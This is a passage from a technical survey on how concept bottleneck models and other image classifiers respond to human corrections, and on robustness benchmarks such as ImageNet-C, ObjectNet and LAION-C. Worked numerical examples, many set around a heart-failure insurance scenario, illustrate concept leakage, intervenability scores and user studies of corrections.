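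### Intervention curves and variable importance

Most researchers report an intervention curve, which plots a model's accuracy or loss against the number of concepts corrected. If an intervention strategy sets k randomly chosen concepts to their true values, the intervenability score is the drop in loss between 0 and k corrections.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reduces the curve to two numbers, the average accuracy after each correction and the average change per correction. Suppose accuracy starts at 60 per cent, falls to 50 after the first correction, and then rises to 70 and 90. The average accuracy is 70 per cent and the average change is 10 points. But the average change is (90 − 60) / 3, so it would be the same if accuracy had never fallen to 50.

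Laguna and colleagues also relate their score to variable importance, which measures how much a model relies on one of its inputs. A common version divides the model's loss when that input is replaced with noise by its loss with the original input. If shuffling the fluid estimates among patients raises the average loss from 0.2 to 0.6, the ratio is 3. An intervenability score that used the same shuffling as its strategy would be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. But corrections normally enter true values, so the score is high only if the model was wrong about concepts that its answer depends on.

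### Correcting a network that has no slots for concepts

The same paper describes how to correct an ordinary network with no labelled concepts:

1. Train a probe to read the concepts from the activations of one layer. This takes a small set of examples with concept labels.
2. When a user enters concept values c′, look for new activations z′ that are close to the original ones, z, but from which the probe reads the user's values. The program does this by minimising λ × (probe's error against c′) + distance(z, z′).
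3. Run the rest of the network on z′.

In a toy version, the layer has two activations, z₁ = 0.7 and z₂ = 0.6, and the probe reads fluid as 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ = 0.9. The nearest point at which it reads 0 is (0.16, −0.12). If the rest of the network computes sigmoid(−2 + 3z₁ + 1.5z₂), moving the activations to that point lowers the probability of heart failure from 0.73 to 0.15, the same drop as in the model with a slot for fluid. The value of λ determines how far the edit goes. With squared error and squared distance, the edit stops halfway when λ = 1, at a reading of 0.45, and lowers the reading to 0.09 when λ = 9.

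The edit can also leave the output unchanged, as in the network that Geiger and colleagues constructed. Suppose the rest of the network computes sigmoid(4z₁ − 3z₂) instead. The applicant still gets 0.73, and the probe reads fluid just as well, but 4z₁ − 3z₂ is 1 both before and after the edit.

Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues had already edited networks through probes in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022), and identified a related difficulty. If a network stores the same fact in two places, the probe may learn to read one while the network uses the other. They therefore hid random activations from the probe during training, so that it had to learn every place the fact was stored. When they used a probe to tell a simple image classifier whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle, the classifier's accuracy rose from about 51 per cent to 53 with an ordinary one-layer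 probe and to 54 with the modified one.

Laguna and colleagues go further and retrain the network to respond. They don't maximise the score alone, because a network could raise it by making worse predictions before correction. Their general objective is

minimise (1 − β) × (loss before correction) + β × (loss after correction)

The experiments used β = 1 and retrained only the layers after the edited one. This leaves the activations the probe reads unchanged, so the probe stays valid. In the toy example, this retraining would move the weights away from 4 and −3 towards values that make the answer depend on what the probe reads.

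### Which networks responded

On artificial data in which 30 concepts fully determined the answer, corrections improved an ordinary network somewhat, and fine-tuning made it respond to them about as well as a concept bottleneck model. Corrections still had a clear effect when the labelled set was cut to 50 examples, 0.5 per cent of its original size.

The main practical test used 54,276 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The networks had to decide whether an X-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 specific labels taken from radiologists' reports. Corrections didn't help the ordinary networks until Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned those networks, which then gained more from corrections than concept bottleneck models did. Even without corrections, fine-tuning raised the probability that a network would rank a random positive case above a random negative one from 0.789 to 0.808.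 This is good evidence that fine-tuning works, but the task is a little artificial, since a radiologist who had checked all 13 labels could mostly answer the question without a network.

They also tried converting a trained network into a bottleneck model by adding a concept layer and a new second stage. On the X-rays, corrections to the converted models helped slightly, made no difference or made them worse. On artificial data with some relevant concepts missing, corrections made the converted models worse.

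Laguna and colleagues don't think every model should have a high score. A good network should ignore concepts that don't predict the answer, and a network that already represents the concepts almost perfectly gains little from being given their true values. The score also depends on the intervention strategy, and some strategies may not lower the loss at all.

A model that already performs well may also gain less from correction. Marcinkevičs (2024, *Explore, Support, and Interact*) tested concept models on ultrasound images of children with suspected appendicitis. Corrections raised the same ranking measure for the diagnosis to at most about 0.85. The best model started at 0.80 and improved only slightly. Corrections also improved predictions of how doctors would treat the child, but did not visibly change predictions of severity.

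### Concept leakage

Suppose the first stage of a model gives a fluid estimate of 0.9 to patients whose fluid comes from heart failure and 0.7 to those whose fluid comes from kidney disease. Both values correctly indicate that fluid is present. The second stage computes the probability of heart failure as sigmoid(20 × (fluid − 0.8)), which is 0.88 for the first group and 0.12 for the second, so the model diagnoses both groups correctly.

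A physician then confirms the fluid by entering 1 for one patient from each group. The probability becomes 0.98 for both. The loss falls by 0.11 for the heart patient but rises by 3.89 for the kidney patient, so the intervenability score for the pair is −1.89, even though the physician entered only true values.

The extra information in the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 is called concept leakage, and entering the true value erases it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. If half of the patients with fluid have heart failure, knowing only about the fluid gives 50 per cent accuracy. The model reaches 100 per cent, so its leakage is 50 percentage points. The measure makes an exception for models with a deliberate path around the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept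 Bottleneck Models* (2025) finds that correcting several concepts can increase an ordinary bottleneck model's errors, and attributes this to leakage.

One remedy is to penalise leakage during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises the information that concept values carry about the picture and rewards the information they carry about the answer. For one jointly trained model on the bird photographs, the penalty lowered a leakage measure from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised accuracy before correction from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent. Average accuracy along the intervention curve rose from 54.4 to 65.6.

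The curves of the ordinary jointly trained models also dipped markedly, while those of the penalised models did not. The figures are inconsistent, possibly because the settings differed between experiments: a curve that starts at 72.7 and only rises cannot average 65.6. The reduction in leakage is clearer, but it is smaller than the increase caused by an incomplete list of concepts. Removing the half of the concepts that best predicted the species raised the leakage measure to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it.

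### Does leakage have to be removed?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals omits scales, a model without leakage may fail to recognise reptiles no matter how many of the listed concepts a person corrects. Its explanations will also be incomplete, a fault that critics usually attribute to leaky models. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign as long as the model stays accurate and continues to benefit from corrections, and recommends training the model to give the right answer when every concept has its true value.

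*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is not enough. It defines intervention harm as the loss after a correction minus the loss before it, which is the intervenability score with its sign reversed. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for benign leakage. In a model with a separate channel for extra information, they require the channel to hold whatever the picture reveals about the answer beyond the concepts, and each concept's information to stay in its own slot. The paper proves that corrections can do any amount of harm even if the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. The second stage has learned to use the extra channel together with the model's mistaken estimates, so correcting an estimate can change how it uses the channel.

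Partial correction, which is more common in practice than full correction, can do harm without any leakage if two errors cancel. Suppose an applicant has clear lungs, an enlarged heart and no heart failure, and the insurer's model estimates fluid at 0.9 and the enlarged heart at 0. The model then gives a 0.67 probability of heart failure. A physician who correctly enters the enlarged heart raises the probability to 0.90 and the loss from 1.10 to 2.31. When the physician also enters "no fluid", the probability falls to 0.38 and the loss to 0.47.

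Training on fully corrected cases doesn't reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever one more correction increases the loss. Training with both objectives made this harm substantially rarer and smaller, and the models stayed about as accurate. They require only that another correction not increase the average loss, so an accurate correction can still make an individual prediction worse.

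Another approach keeps the extra information but separates it from the concepts. Marcinkevičs trained a model for animal photographs to keep its additional features uncorrelated with its concept estimates. The model was less accurate before correction but gained more from corrections and ended up more accurate.

### Corrections on unfamiliar pictures

An expert's corrections should be especially useful when a picture is noisy but still readable, because the network is then likely to make mistakes that a person would not. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that many concept models benefit less from corrections for such pictures.

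Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white dots, to test pictures. In a plain bottleneck model, correcting all the concepts made accuracy on noisy pictures the same as on clean ones, because the second stage received the same numbers in both cases. Concept embedding models stayed much less accurate on the noisy pictures. Correcting a concept in these models selects its "present" or "absent" list of numbers, but the network computes both lists from the picture, so the noise distorts them. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

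The paper's own model, MixCEM, splits each list into a fixed part, the same for every picture, and a part computed from the picture. It multiplies the second part by 1 − H, where H is the uncertainty of the concept estimate in bits. The model keeps 92 per cent of the picture-specific part when the estimate is 0.99, 53 per cent when it is 0.9, and none when it is 0.5. Training also drops the picture-specific parts at random and penalises the model for wrong answers it gives using only the fixed parts and the true concepts.

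MixCEM classified 74.5 per cent of clean bird photographs correctly with a quarter of the concepts available, about the same as a concept embedding model and far more than the plain bottleneck's 56.5 per cent. With noise and corrections, it did much better than the other models that let extra information through. Its largest improvement over concept embedding models, about 48 per cent, was on animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts.

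Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also propose a minimum standard. After a correction, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. MixCEM met an estimate of this standard nearly everywhere, even on noisy pictures. The exceptions were on two collections with unreliable concept labels. MixCEM can't help when a picture is too poor for even the expert to judge the concept, and it didn't always regain the full accuracy it has on clean pictures.

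### Where the network stores its evidence

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, revised 2026) suggest that responsiveness also depends on how a network organises the evidence for each concept. They sorted a network's filters, the units that each detect a visual pattern, into 16 groups whose members tend to be active together. Coherence measures whether the filters in a group respond to the same concept. Coverage measures how much of the evidence for a concept lies in one group. The integrity score is the square root of coherence × coverage.

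For the bird photographs, this score was 0.50 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.36 for a concept embedding model. A model trained to form distinct groups scored √(0.858 × 0.443) = 0.62. Compared with the concept embedding model, it gained more from true corrections and lost more from false ones, which suggests that its answers depended more on the concepts. Masking the background also affected it the least, although its accuracy still fell by 41.5 per cent of its original value.

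The link between integrity and responsiveness is less consistent than these results suggest. The new model had a higher integrity score than the ordinary bottleneck model but did not gain quite as much from true corrections. All the figures come from single training runs, and Huang and colleagues describe their findings as associations that don't establish a cause.

### Missing concepts and unreliable labels

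With photographs, it is hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the model, the list of concepts or the labels. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using artificial test data. In one task, models sort pictures of fictional robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" according to a known rule about their body parts. An ordinary network sorted 88 per cent correctly.

A plain bottleneck model given exactly the concepts in the rule started at 84.5 per cent accuracy and reached 92.0 after a program corrected every uncertain concept. With a more realistic list, which replaced "foot shape" with the six kinds of foot seen in training, the model went from 77.6 to 85.7 per cent and never matched the ordinary network. Forty per cent of the test robots had a kind of foot that wasn't on the list. Even with every concept corrected, the model was right about only 77 per cent of these robots,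 compared with 92 per cent of the others. Three more elaborate designs that let extra information through did not beat the ordinary network with this list either.

When another model labelled the training concepts, correcting concepts to their true values reduced the plain bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent. To find out why, the researchers replaced each model's concept estimates with the same estimates rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although the rounding changed no yes-or-no answer. The loss therefore came from replacing graded values with yes-or-no values, as with the 0.9 and 0.7 in the fluid example.

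Expert knowledge built into a model can also make it less responsive to correction. The models could not detect better than chance whether a robot had knees, one of the relevant concepts. The researchers imposed a plausible but wrong rule that, in effect, set the weight on knees to zero. This made the bottleneck model more accurate before correction, because it no longer relied on guesses, so a developer who looked only at uncorrected accuracy would have kept the rule. But the model's gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to 1 or 2, and it ended up less accurate than the unrestricted model.

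### What the score leaves out

A responsiveness score depends on both the model and the kind of corrector. In the robot task, a simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80 per cent of the concepts correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the gain from perfect corrections, but the language model's achieved only 11 per cent, because its mistakes were mostly about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. More corrections from the expert weren't always better. With the exact list of concepts, having the expert check at most one concept per robot raised the bottleneck model's accuracy to 88.6 per cent, but checking every uncertain concept left it at 86.0 per cent.

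The score also leaves out the corrector's time. In a second task from *Measuring What Matters*, models check Sudoku boards against 27 rules and pass uncertain boards to a person. The benchmark measures work saved as the share of boards the model decides minus the share of rules the person has to check. For the plain bottleneck model, work saved was 79.8 per cent without help, 81.9 with up to three checks per uncertain board, and 74.5 with all 27. These differences are within the margin of error, but they show how a model can decide more boards and still save less work.

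A high initial loss can raise the score. A model whose loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 scores 1.5, and one whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.1 scores 0.3, although the second makes better predictions before and after correction. Anyone comparing models therefore needs each model's initial and corrected losses as well as the difference.

The score also does not measure whether a model does what the user wants. Suppose an applicant does have fluid in the lung and heart failure, the model gives the same 0.73, and a physician mistakenly enters "no fluid". The insurer's formula uses the new entry, the probability falls to 0.15, and the case contributes −1.55 to the score. If the entry had no effect on the model's output, the case would contribute zero. Laguna and colleagues give a similar example, in which they edited the concepts for a correctly recognised photograph of a grizzly bear and changed their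 network's answer to "polar bear". The edit gave the user full control over the answer, but it would lower the model's score.

Calculating the score requires the right answer for every case, and the usual intervention strategies also require the true concept values. An insurer could use old scans where specialists later confirmed the findings and diagnosis. A lender has a harder problem because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

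## In what sense does a robustness benchmark intervene?

In a robustness benchmark, a program alters pictures and counts how often a network still classifies them correctly. Schölkopf and colleagues describe spatial shifts, blur and changes in brightness or contrast as "simple algorithmically generated interventions".

### What changes and what stays the same

Blurring the refused applicant's X-ray adds one step to the structural causal model: picture := blur(original, severity). This is a soft intervention, because the new picture still depends on what the scanner recorded. The blur doesn't change the network's weights or the applicant's heart. Swapping the scanner markers in the hospital example was the same kind of test, and that network failed it.

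Altering a picture shouldn't change its correct label, because a picture doesn't cause what it shows. Schölkopf and colleagues imagine a writer who draws digits from a list. Smudging the drawings doesn't change the list. In another of their set-ups, a person labels pictures by looking at them, so a bad enough smudge could change the label from 7 to 1. ImageNet's labels also come from people looking at photographs, so reusing them for altered photographs further assumes that a person could still tell what the picture shows. That assumption is safe for a slight blur but false for a picture blurred to an even grey.

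### ImageNet-C and its metric

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet's validation pictures. It has 15 types of corruption in four categories:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
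- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 types has five levels of severity, so there are 75 altered versions of every picture. The changes are not perfectly separate, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the files as lightly compressed JPEGs. A picture with added noise therefore also has slight compression damage.

Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two are hard to compare. The metric therefore divides a network's errors by those of a baseline, AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption type c, with E as the percentage of wrong answers at severity s,

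corruption error = Σ E(network, s, c) / Σ E(AlexNet, s, c), summed over s = 1 to 5

With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's errors (%) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| Baseline's errors (%) | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 395 |

The corruption error is 250/395, or 63 per cent. The mean corruption error is the average of this figure over the 15 corruption types, and is 100 for AlexNet by definition. ResNet-50, a common later network, scored 76.7. It improved on AlexNet much more for brightness (57) than for frosted-glass blur (89).

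A low score can simply mean that a network classifies all kinds of pictures well. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clean pictures. Suppose the clean errors in the example are 20 per cent for the network and 50 per cent for the baseline. The relative error is then (250 − 100) / (395 − 250), or 103 per cent. The network makes fewer mistakes than the baseline at every severity, but it loses slightly more accuracy under corruption. Similarly, in the real results, accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from AlexNet to ResNet, but relative robustness hardly changed.

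ImageNet-C measures average performance over corruptions chosen without regard to the network. Adversarial robustness is a worst case, the accuracy that remains after an attacker has picked the most damaging small change for that particular network:

corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

adversarial robustness = minimum over small changes δ of P(f(x + δ) = y)

Hendrycks and Dietterich's companion test, ImageNet-P, measures whether a network's answer stays the same, right or wrong. It uses sequences of more than 30 frames in which, for example, a picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. If a network's answers for five frames are "stop", "stop", "yield", "stop" and "stop", the answer changes at two of the four steps, so the flip probability is 0.5. A network that answered "yield" every time would get a perfect 0, even if the picture showed a stop sign.

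### Changes that alter the right answer

AlRegib's group had built a similar test for traffic signs two years earlier. *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) contains more than two million pictures of 14 types of sign, some from video of Belgian streets and some from a game engine. The group used video-effects software to add 12 kinds of difficulty, such as rain, haze and a dirty lens, at five levels each. The main test applied all 60 combinations to 3,334 real pictures.

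Some of these changes had little effect on the simple classifiers of the time. Darkening reduced their accuracy by a few per cent at most, because a preparatory step evened out the brightness. Removing colour made no difference to methods that used only greyscale pictures. But codec errors, which displace parts of the picture, reduced accuracy by at least 30 per cent even at the mildest level. Temel and colleagues concede that a sign can shift completely out of the cropped picture, in which case nobody could recognise it, even though the label is still correct for the street.

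They also tried adding horizontally flipped pictures to the training data without changing the labels, which lowered average accuracy on traffic signs by 6.78 per cent. Schölkopf and colleagues list this flipping as a common way to teach a network what to ignore, and it is harmless for most photographs. But a "no parking" sign has one diagonal line, and a "no stopping" sign has two that cross. After training on both versions of "no parking", a simple model had learned a pattern with crossed lines and confused the two signs. The problem is worse with turning signs, because a mirrored "no left turn" is a "no right turn". Someone who knows what the labels mean therefore has to decide which changes preserve them.

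*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a more recent collection, TS-1M, to test more than the effects of added rain and blur. These tests include measuring how well models recognise rare signs and signs from different parts of the world.

### Changing the scene instead of the picture

Photographs of chairs usually show them upright, from the front and in a suitable room. To avoid these patterns in *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) intervened before anyone took the picture. They paid people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph objects at home. An app told each worker which of four rooms to use, which of 50 rotations to give the object and which of three viewpoints to photograph it from, all chosen at random by a program.

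Random assignment makes this method closer to a clinical trial than blurring is. It breaks the usual association between the kind of object and its surroundings, just as a coin toss breaks the one between severity and scanner. As in trials, compliance was imperfect. Workers could turn objects only to within about 20 degrees of the target, and Barbu and colleagues discarded about 48 per cent of the 95,824 pictures, often because people had photographed a screen. The remaining 50,000 pictures show 313 kinds of object.

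Six networks trained on ImageNet performed 40 to 45 per cent worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues attribute this to the three controls. The comparison isolates the cause less well than one between a picture and its blurred copy, because no ObjectNet picture is paired with one of the same object in its usual pose. The two collections also differ in other ways, such as who took the pictures and why. ObjectNet records the room, rotation and viewpoint of each picture, which allows comparisons within the collection. Some correlations remain, however, because certain objects come in typical colours and people are more likely to hold some objects than others. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) also points out that the collection is limited to movable indoor objects of moderate size.

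### Have the models met the test before?

Scores on both benchmarks have improved greatly. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) correctly classified 88.2 per cent of ObjectNet pictures of the 113 kinds of object that ImageNet also covers, and 79.0 per cent of pictures across all 313 kinds. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, compared with 22.7 for the next best model tested.

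Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, doubt that such scores still measure how models handle unfamiliar images. A network trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs had few examples of fog or heavy compression to learn from. Newer models learn from enormous collections of web pictures, which contain plenty of both. Li and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION, for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar pictures. A good score may therefore reflect training on similar corruptions.

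The replacement, LAION-C, alters pictures in six ways that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, one covers it with stickers, and another redraws it as bent vertical lines. The rest add digital glitches, geometric shapes or a chequerboard of light and dark squares. On a standard measure of the distance between sets of pictures, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it.

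Such odd changes could make the task impossible, so Li and colleagues retrained one large model on them to see how much usable information was left. Its accuracy rose from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent with stickers and from 45.2 to 80.6 per cent with mosaics. They also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The best models roughly matched the best participants on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and did far better on the other three changes. People still did better than the models on the most severe vertical lines.

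This is good evidence that the progress is real and not only the result of practice. It doesn't show that the models recognise objects as people do. Their mistakes overlapped only modestly with people's, and Li and colleagues think the models probably also use the background. A network can still answer correctly after a change because it relies on something the change didn't affect. For example, the hospital's network, which uses only the scanner's marker, would pass any blur test that kept the marker legible.

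### Questions about altered pictures

Researchers now run similar tests on models that answer questions about pictures. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts the ImageNet-C approach to these models. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open-weight models with 49 types of change, or 133 settings when severity is included. They changed only the pictures, not the questions.

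Severity was a poor predictor of difficulty. On one set of questions, a mild frosted-glass blur reduced average accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while severe darkening reduced it by only 1.6. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and stretching.

These models can often guess an answer from the question alone, so Saxena and colleagues divide each loss by what the picture contributes:

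relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture)

One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered 88.4 per cent of these questions correctly with the picture and 40.2 per cent without it. The worst corruption lowered its accuracy by 26.3 points, or 55 per cent of the gain from having the picture. On a harder set of exam-style questions, the picture raised accuracy by only 7.1 points and the worst corruption lowered it by 7.4, so the model did slightly worse with the corrupted picture than with no picture.

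Two of the most damaging changes were turning the picture upside down and inverting its colours, which lowered scores by 10.1 points on the easier questions. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that the models depend on orientation and absolute colour. But if a question asks what colour a car is, inverting the colours changes the right answer. A model that correctly described the altered picture would be marked wrong, so part of the measured weakness may come from labels that are no longer correct.

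### Sampling changes or proving a bound

A network that withstands all 75 corruptions in ImageNet-C may still fail on a mosaic. Schölkopf and colleagues define a stricter standard, the worst expected loss over every distribution that a given set of interventions can produce. Training on a sample of those distributions doesn't guarantee a low worst-case loss, because the error on the others can be arbitrarily large.

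*Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) presents a method for computing an upper limit for a whole set of interventions at once. The method needs a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable. In the paper's main example, a car insurer uses a driver's age, driving history and type of car to predict whether a claim's medical costs will be high. Drivers may adapt to get a cheaper policy, for instance by hiding an accident.

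A simplified example shows how the limit arises. High costs occur in 7.2 per cent of cases. Suppose 35 per cent of the drivers with high costs report a clean history, and the classifier predicts low costs for them and high costs for the rest. The insurer then misses high costs in 0.072 × 0.35 = 2.5 per cent of all cases. The 0.35 is a weighted average of 1 for a miss and 0 for a correct prediction, 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0. If drivers can report whatever they like, the method replaces this average with the larger value, 1, and the limit becomes 7.2 per cent. The method can do this for every variable that can change in a single pass through the calculation, even for a set of about 10³⁶ interventions. For that set, the true worst-case probability of a miss was between 0.3275 and 0.3433.

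The upper limits for the full example were:

| What drivers can change | High costs the classifier misses | High costs overall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Make and model of car | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning inside the car | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Changing the reported history fools the classifier without raising the cost of anyone's injuries. Poorer cushioning does raise costs, so the right answer changes and a good classifier should change its prediction too. This classifier can't, because cushioning isn't one of its inputs. Wang and colleagues criticise common definitions of robustness for ignoring the possibility that the right answer changes.

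The guarantee depends on the causal graph being correct. If drivers can also lie about their age and the insurer hasn't allowed for it, the limits no longer hold. The method also requires inputs with a limited number of separate values, such as age bands or car types. For photographs, a sample of corruptions is much easier to produce, although it proves less.

### Robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability as invariance

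Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the idea of stability under intervention to other goals. A model meets an invariance requirement if its behaviour or performance stays stable under a stated set of changes. The goals differ in what changes:

| Goal | What changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The environment, such as the hospital | The model's performance stays stable |
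| Fairness | A protected attribute, such as age | Predictions stay stable, overall or among people with the same true outcome |
| Privacy | One person's record in the training data | The outputs stay nearly the same |
| Explainability | Relevant or irrelevant features | Predictions respond to the relevant ones in a predictable way and ignore the rest |

This explains why the goals conflict. In an artificial example, a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects both laboratory results, which are a legitimate reason for a prediction, and type of insurance, which Binkyte and colleagues treat as an unfair stand-in for age. A method that removes all influence of age suppresses both and makes the predictions less accurate. With a causal graph, a developer can remove the influence of insurance and keep that of the laboratory results. In their simulation,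 a model built this way performed best on fairness, privacy and explainability. Binkyte and colleagues say they chose the example to show the conflicts clearly, so it can't establish how often causal knowledge would help in practice.

The account does not cover a person's power to change an outcome. Its requirements all apply to the function that turns inputs into predictions, and an underwriter who grants cover despite the 0.73 does not change that function. Its version of privacy limits how much one record can affect the model. An insurer could meet that requirement and still refuse every request to correct or erase a scan, which would fail the privacy engineers' test of intervenability. Binkyte and colleagues do discuss recourse, meaning changes that people could make to their own circumstances to get a different result. But the refused applicant's lungs are already clear, so the applicant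 has no such change to make and needs someone who can overrule the decision.

### What a benchmark requires

A robustness test needs changes that the tester can control and repeat. Saxena and colleagues fix the random numbers for each picture so that every model receives the same blur. The tester also needs the correct answers and a reason to think they still hold after the change. ImageNet-P doesn't need the answers because it measures only stability.

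The network must accept many queries and stay the same throughout the test. The tester needs only its outputs, not access to its internals. The test material must also stay out of the training data. Barbu and colleagues forbid training on ObjectNet and put a one-pixel red border around each picture, which helps others find copies in a training set.

An insurer could meet all these conditions with old scans and confirmed diagnoses. Suppose it makes 100 slightly blurred copies of the refused applicant's X-ray, and the network's output stays between 0.70 and 0.76, so the system refuses cover 100 times. This result is perfect on a measure of stability, but a test that uses the true diagnosis counts 100 errors, because the applicant doesn't have heart failure. The physician who enters "no fluid" wants the same network to change its answer. A network can stay stable under blur and still respond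 to a corrected finding, since these are different changes, but a good score on blurred copies is no evidence that it will respond to the physician.

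## Do interventions by real people improve decisions?

In simulations, a concept bottleneck model usually becomes more accurate when a program enters the true concept values. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people made the corrections instead, and most of the gain disappeared.

Their first study involved 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at ten photographs of skin and decided whether they showed malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model gave a diagnosis and estimates for 22 clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". Each concept had a slider from 0 to 1, and moving it updated the model's diagnosis.

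In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. The model read the cards from a picture and suggested a move. Half the players had a model that found the best move for 98.9 per cent of test pictures. The other half had a model that was trained on cards with differently designed aces and sevens and found the best move for 81.3 per cent. In each half, 26 players had sliders.

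The players' corrections made the accurate model's suggestions worse but left the inaccurate model's suggestions as good as before or better. The moves they then chose followed a similar pattern. In the groups that had sliders but no heatmaps, players with the accurate model chose the best move 83.8 per cent of the time if they used the sliders and 86.6 per cent if they didn't. With the inaccurate model, the figures were 84.3 and 75.7 per cent. These groups had only 13 people each, and the players decided whether to use the sliders. Across the whole study, the difference between players who used the sliders and those who didn't was not statistically significant.

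Seven of the 12 dermatology experts moved a slider. Their changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but the model's diagnoses stayed about the same or got worse. Experts who used the sliders got 78.6 per cent of the diagnoses right, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who didn't. The model alone correctly diagnosed seven of the ten photographs.

Furby and colleagues conclude from these results that the sliders had one benefit, which was helping the experts trust the model to the right degree. When the experts left the sliders alone, they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time, which is more often than it was right. When they used the sliders, they agreed with its first diagnosis 66 per cent of the time, close to its real accuracy. Another explanation is that the experts used the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis.

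### Why simulations promise more

The people in these studies often moved a slider to see what would happen, whereas a simulated expert changes a concept to its true value and then leaves it alone. Furby and colleagues counted a change as an error correction if the person set a concept once, to a value near 0 or 1. Only 83 of the blackjack players' 243 changes met both conditions. The rest were repeated changes or values in the middle of the scale, and in 60 cases the player ended up close to the original value.

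This kind of exploring could cause trouble at the insurer. Suppose a physician drags the refused applicant's fluid estimate from 0.9 to 0.5, which lowers the predicted probability of heart failure to 0.45, just below the threshold for refusal. The physician may be unable to tell from the scan, or may only want to see where the decision changes. A system that treats the last slider position as a medical finding would grant cover in either case.

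In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier work treated the person intervening as always certain and right. They asked people to label bird photographs with degrees of confidence instead of yes or no, and studied how existing models handled uncertain corrections. Training on uncertain labels helped with some of the weaknesses they found.

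People also use concepts differently from the model. Only 14 of the dermatology experts' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis, so the experts were often correcting signs that carried little weight in its second stage. Similarly, a blackjack player may follow a different strategy from the one in the published guide used to label the model's training data. Correcting the concepts that matter to the player then might not lead the model to the right move.

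### A larger test

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, criticise the blackjack study for its small groups and for using sliders for yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten. Their own two experiments had 705 participants. One group of 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, and another 342 sorted photographs of birds into two species of sparrow. Everybody classified ten items. The model used six concepts and was right about eight items in ten. The researchers assigned people at random to four kinds of support:

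| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that the person could change | 83% | 83% |

With the sparrows, only the two groups that saw the concepts did significantly better than people without support. Being able to change the concepts brought almost no further benefit.

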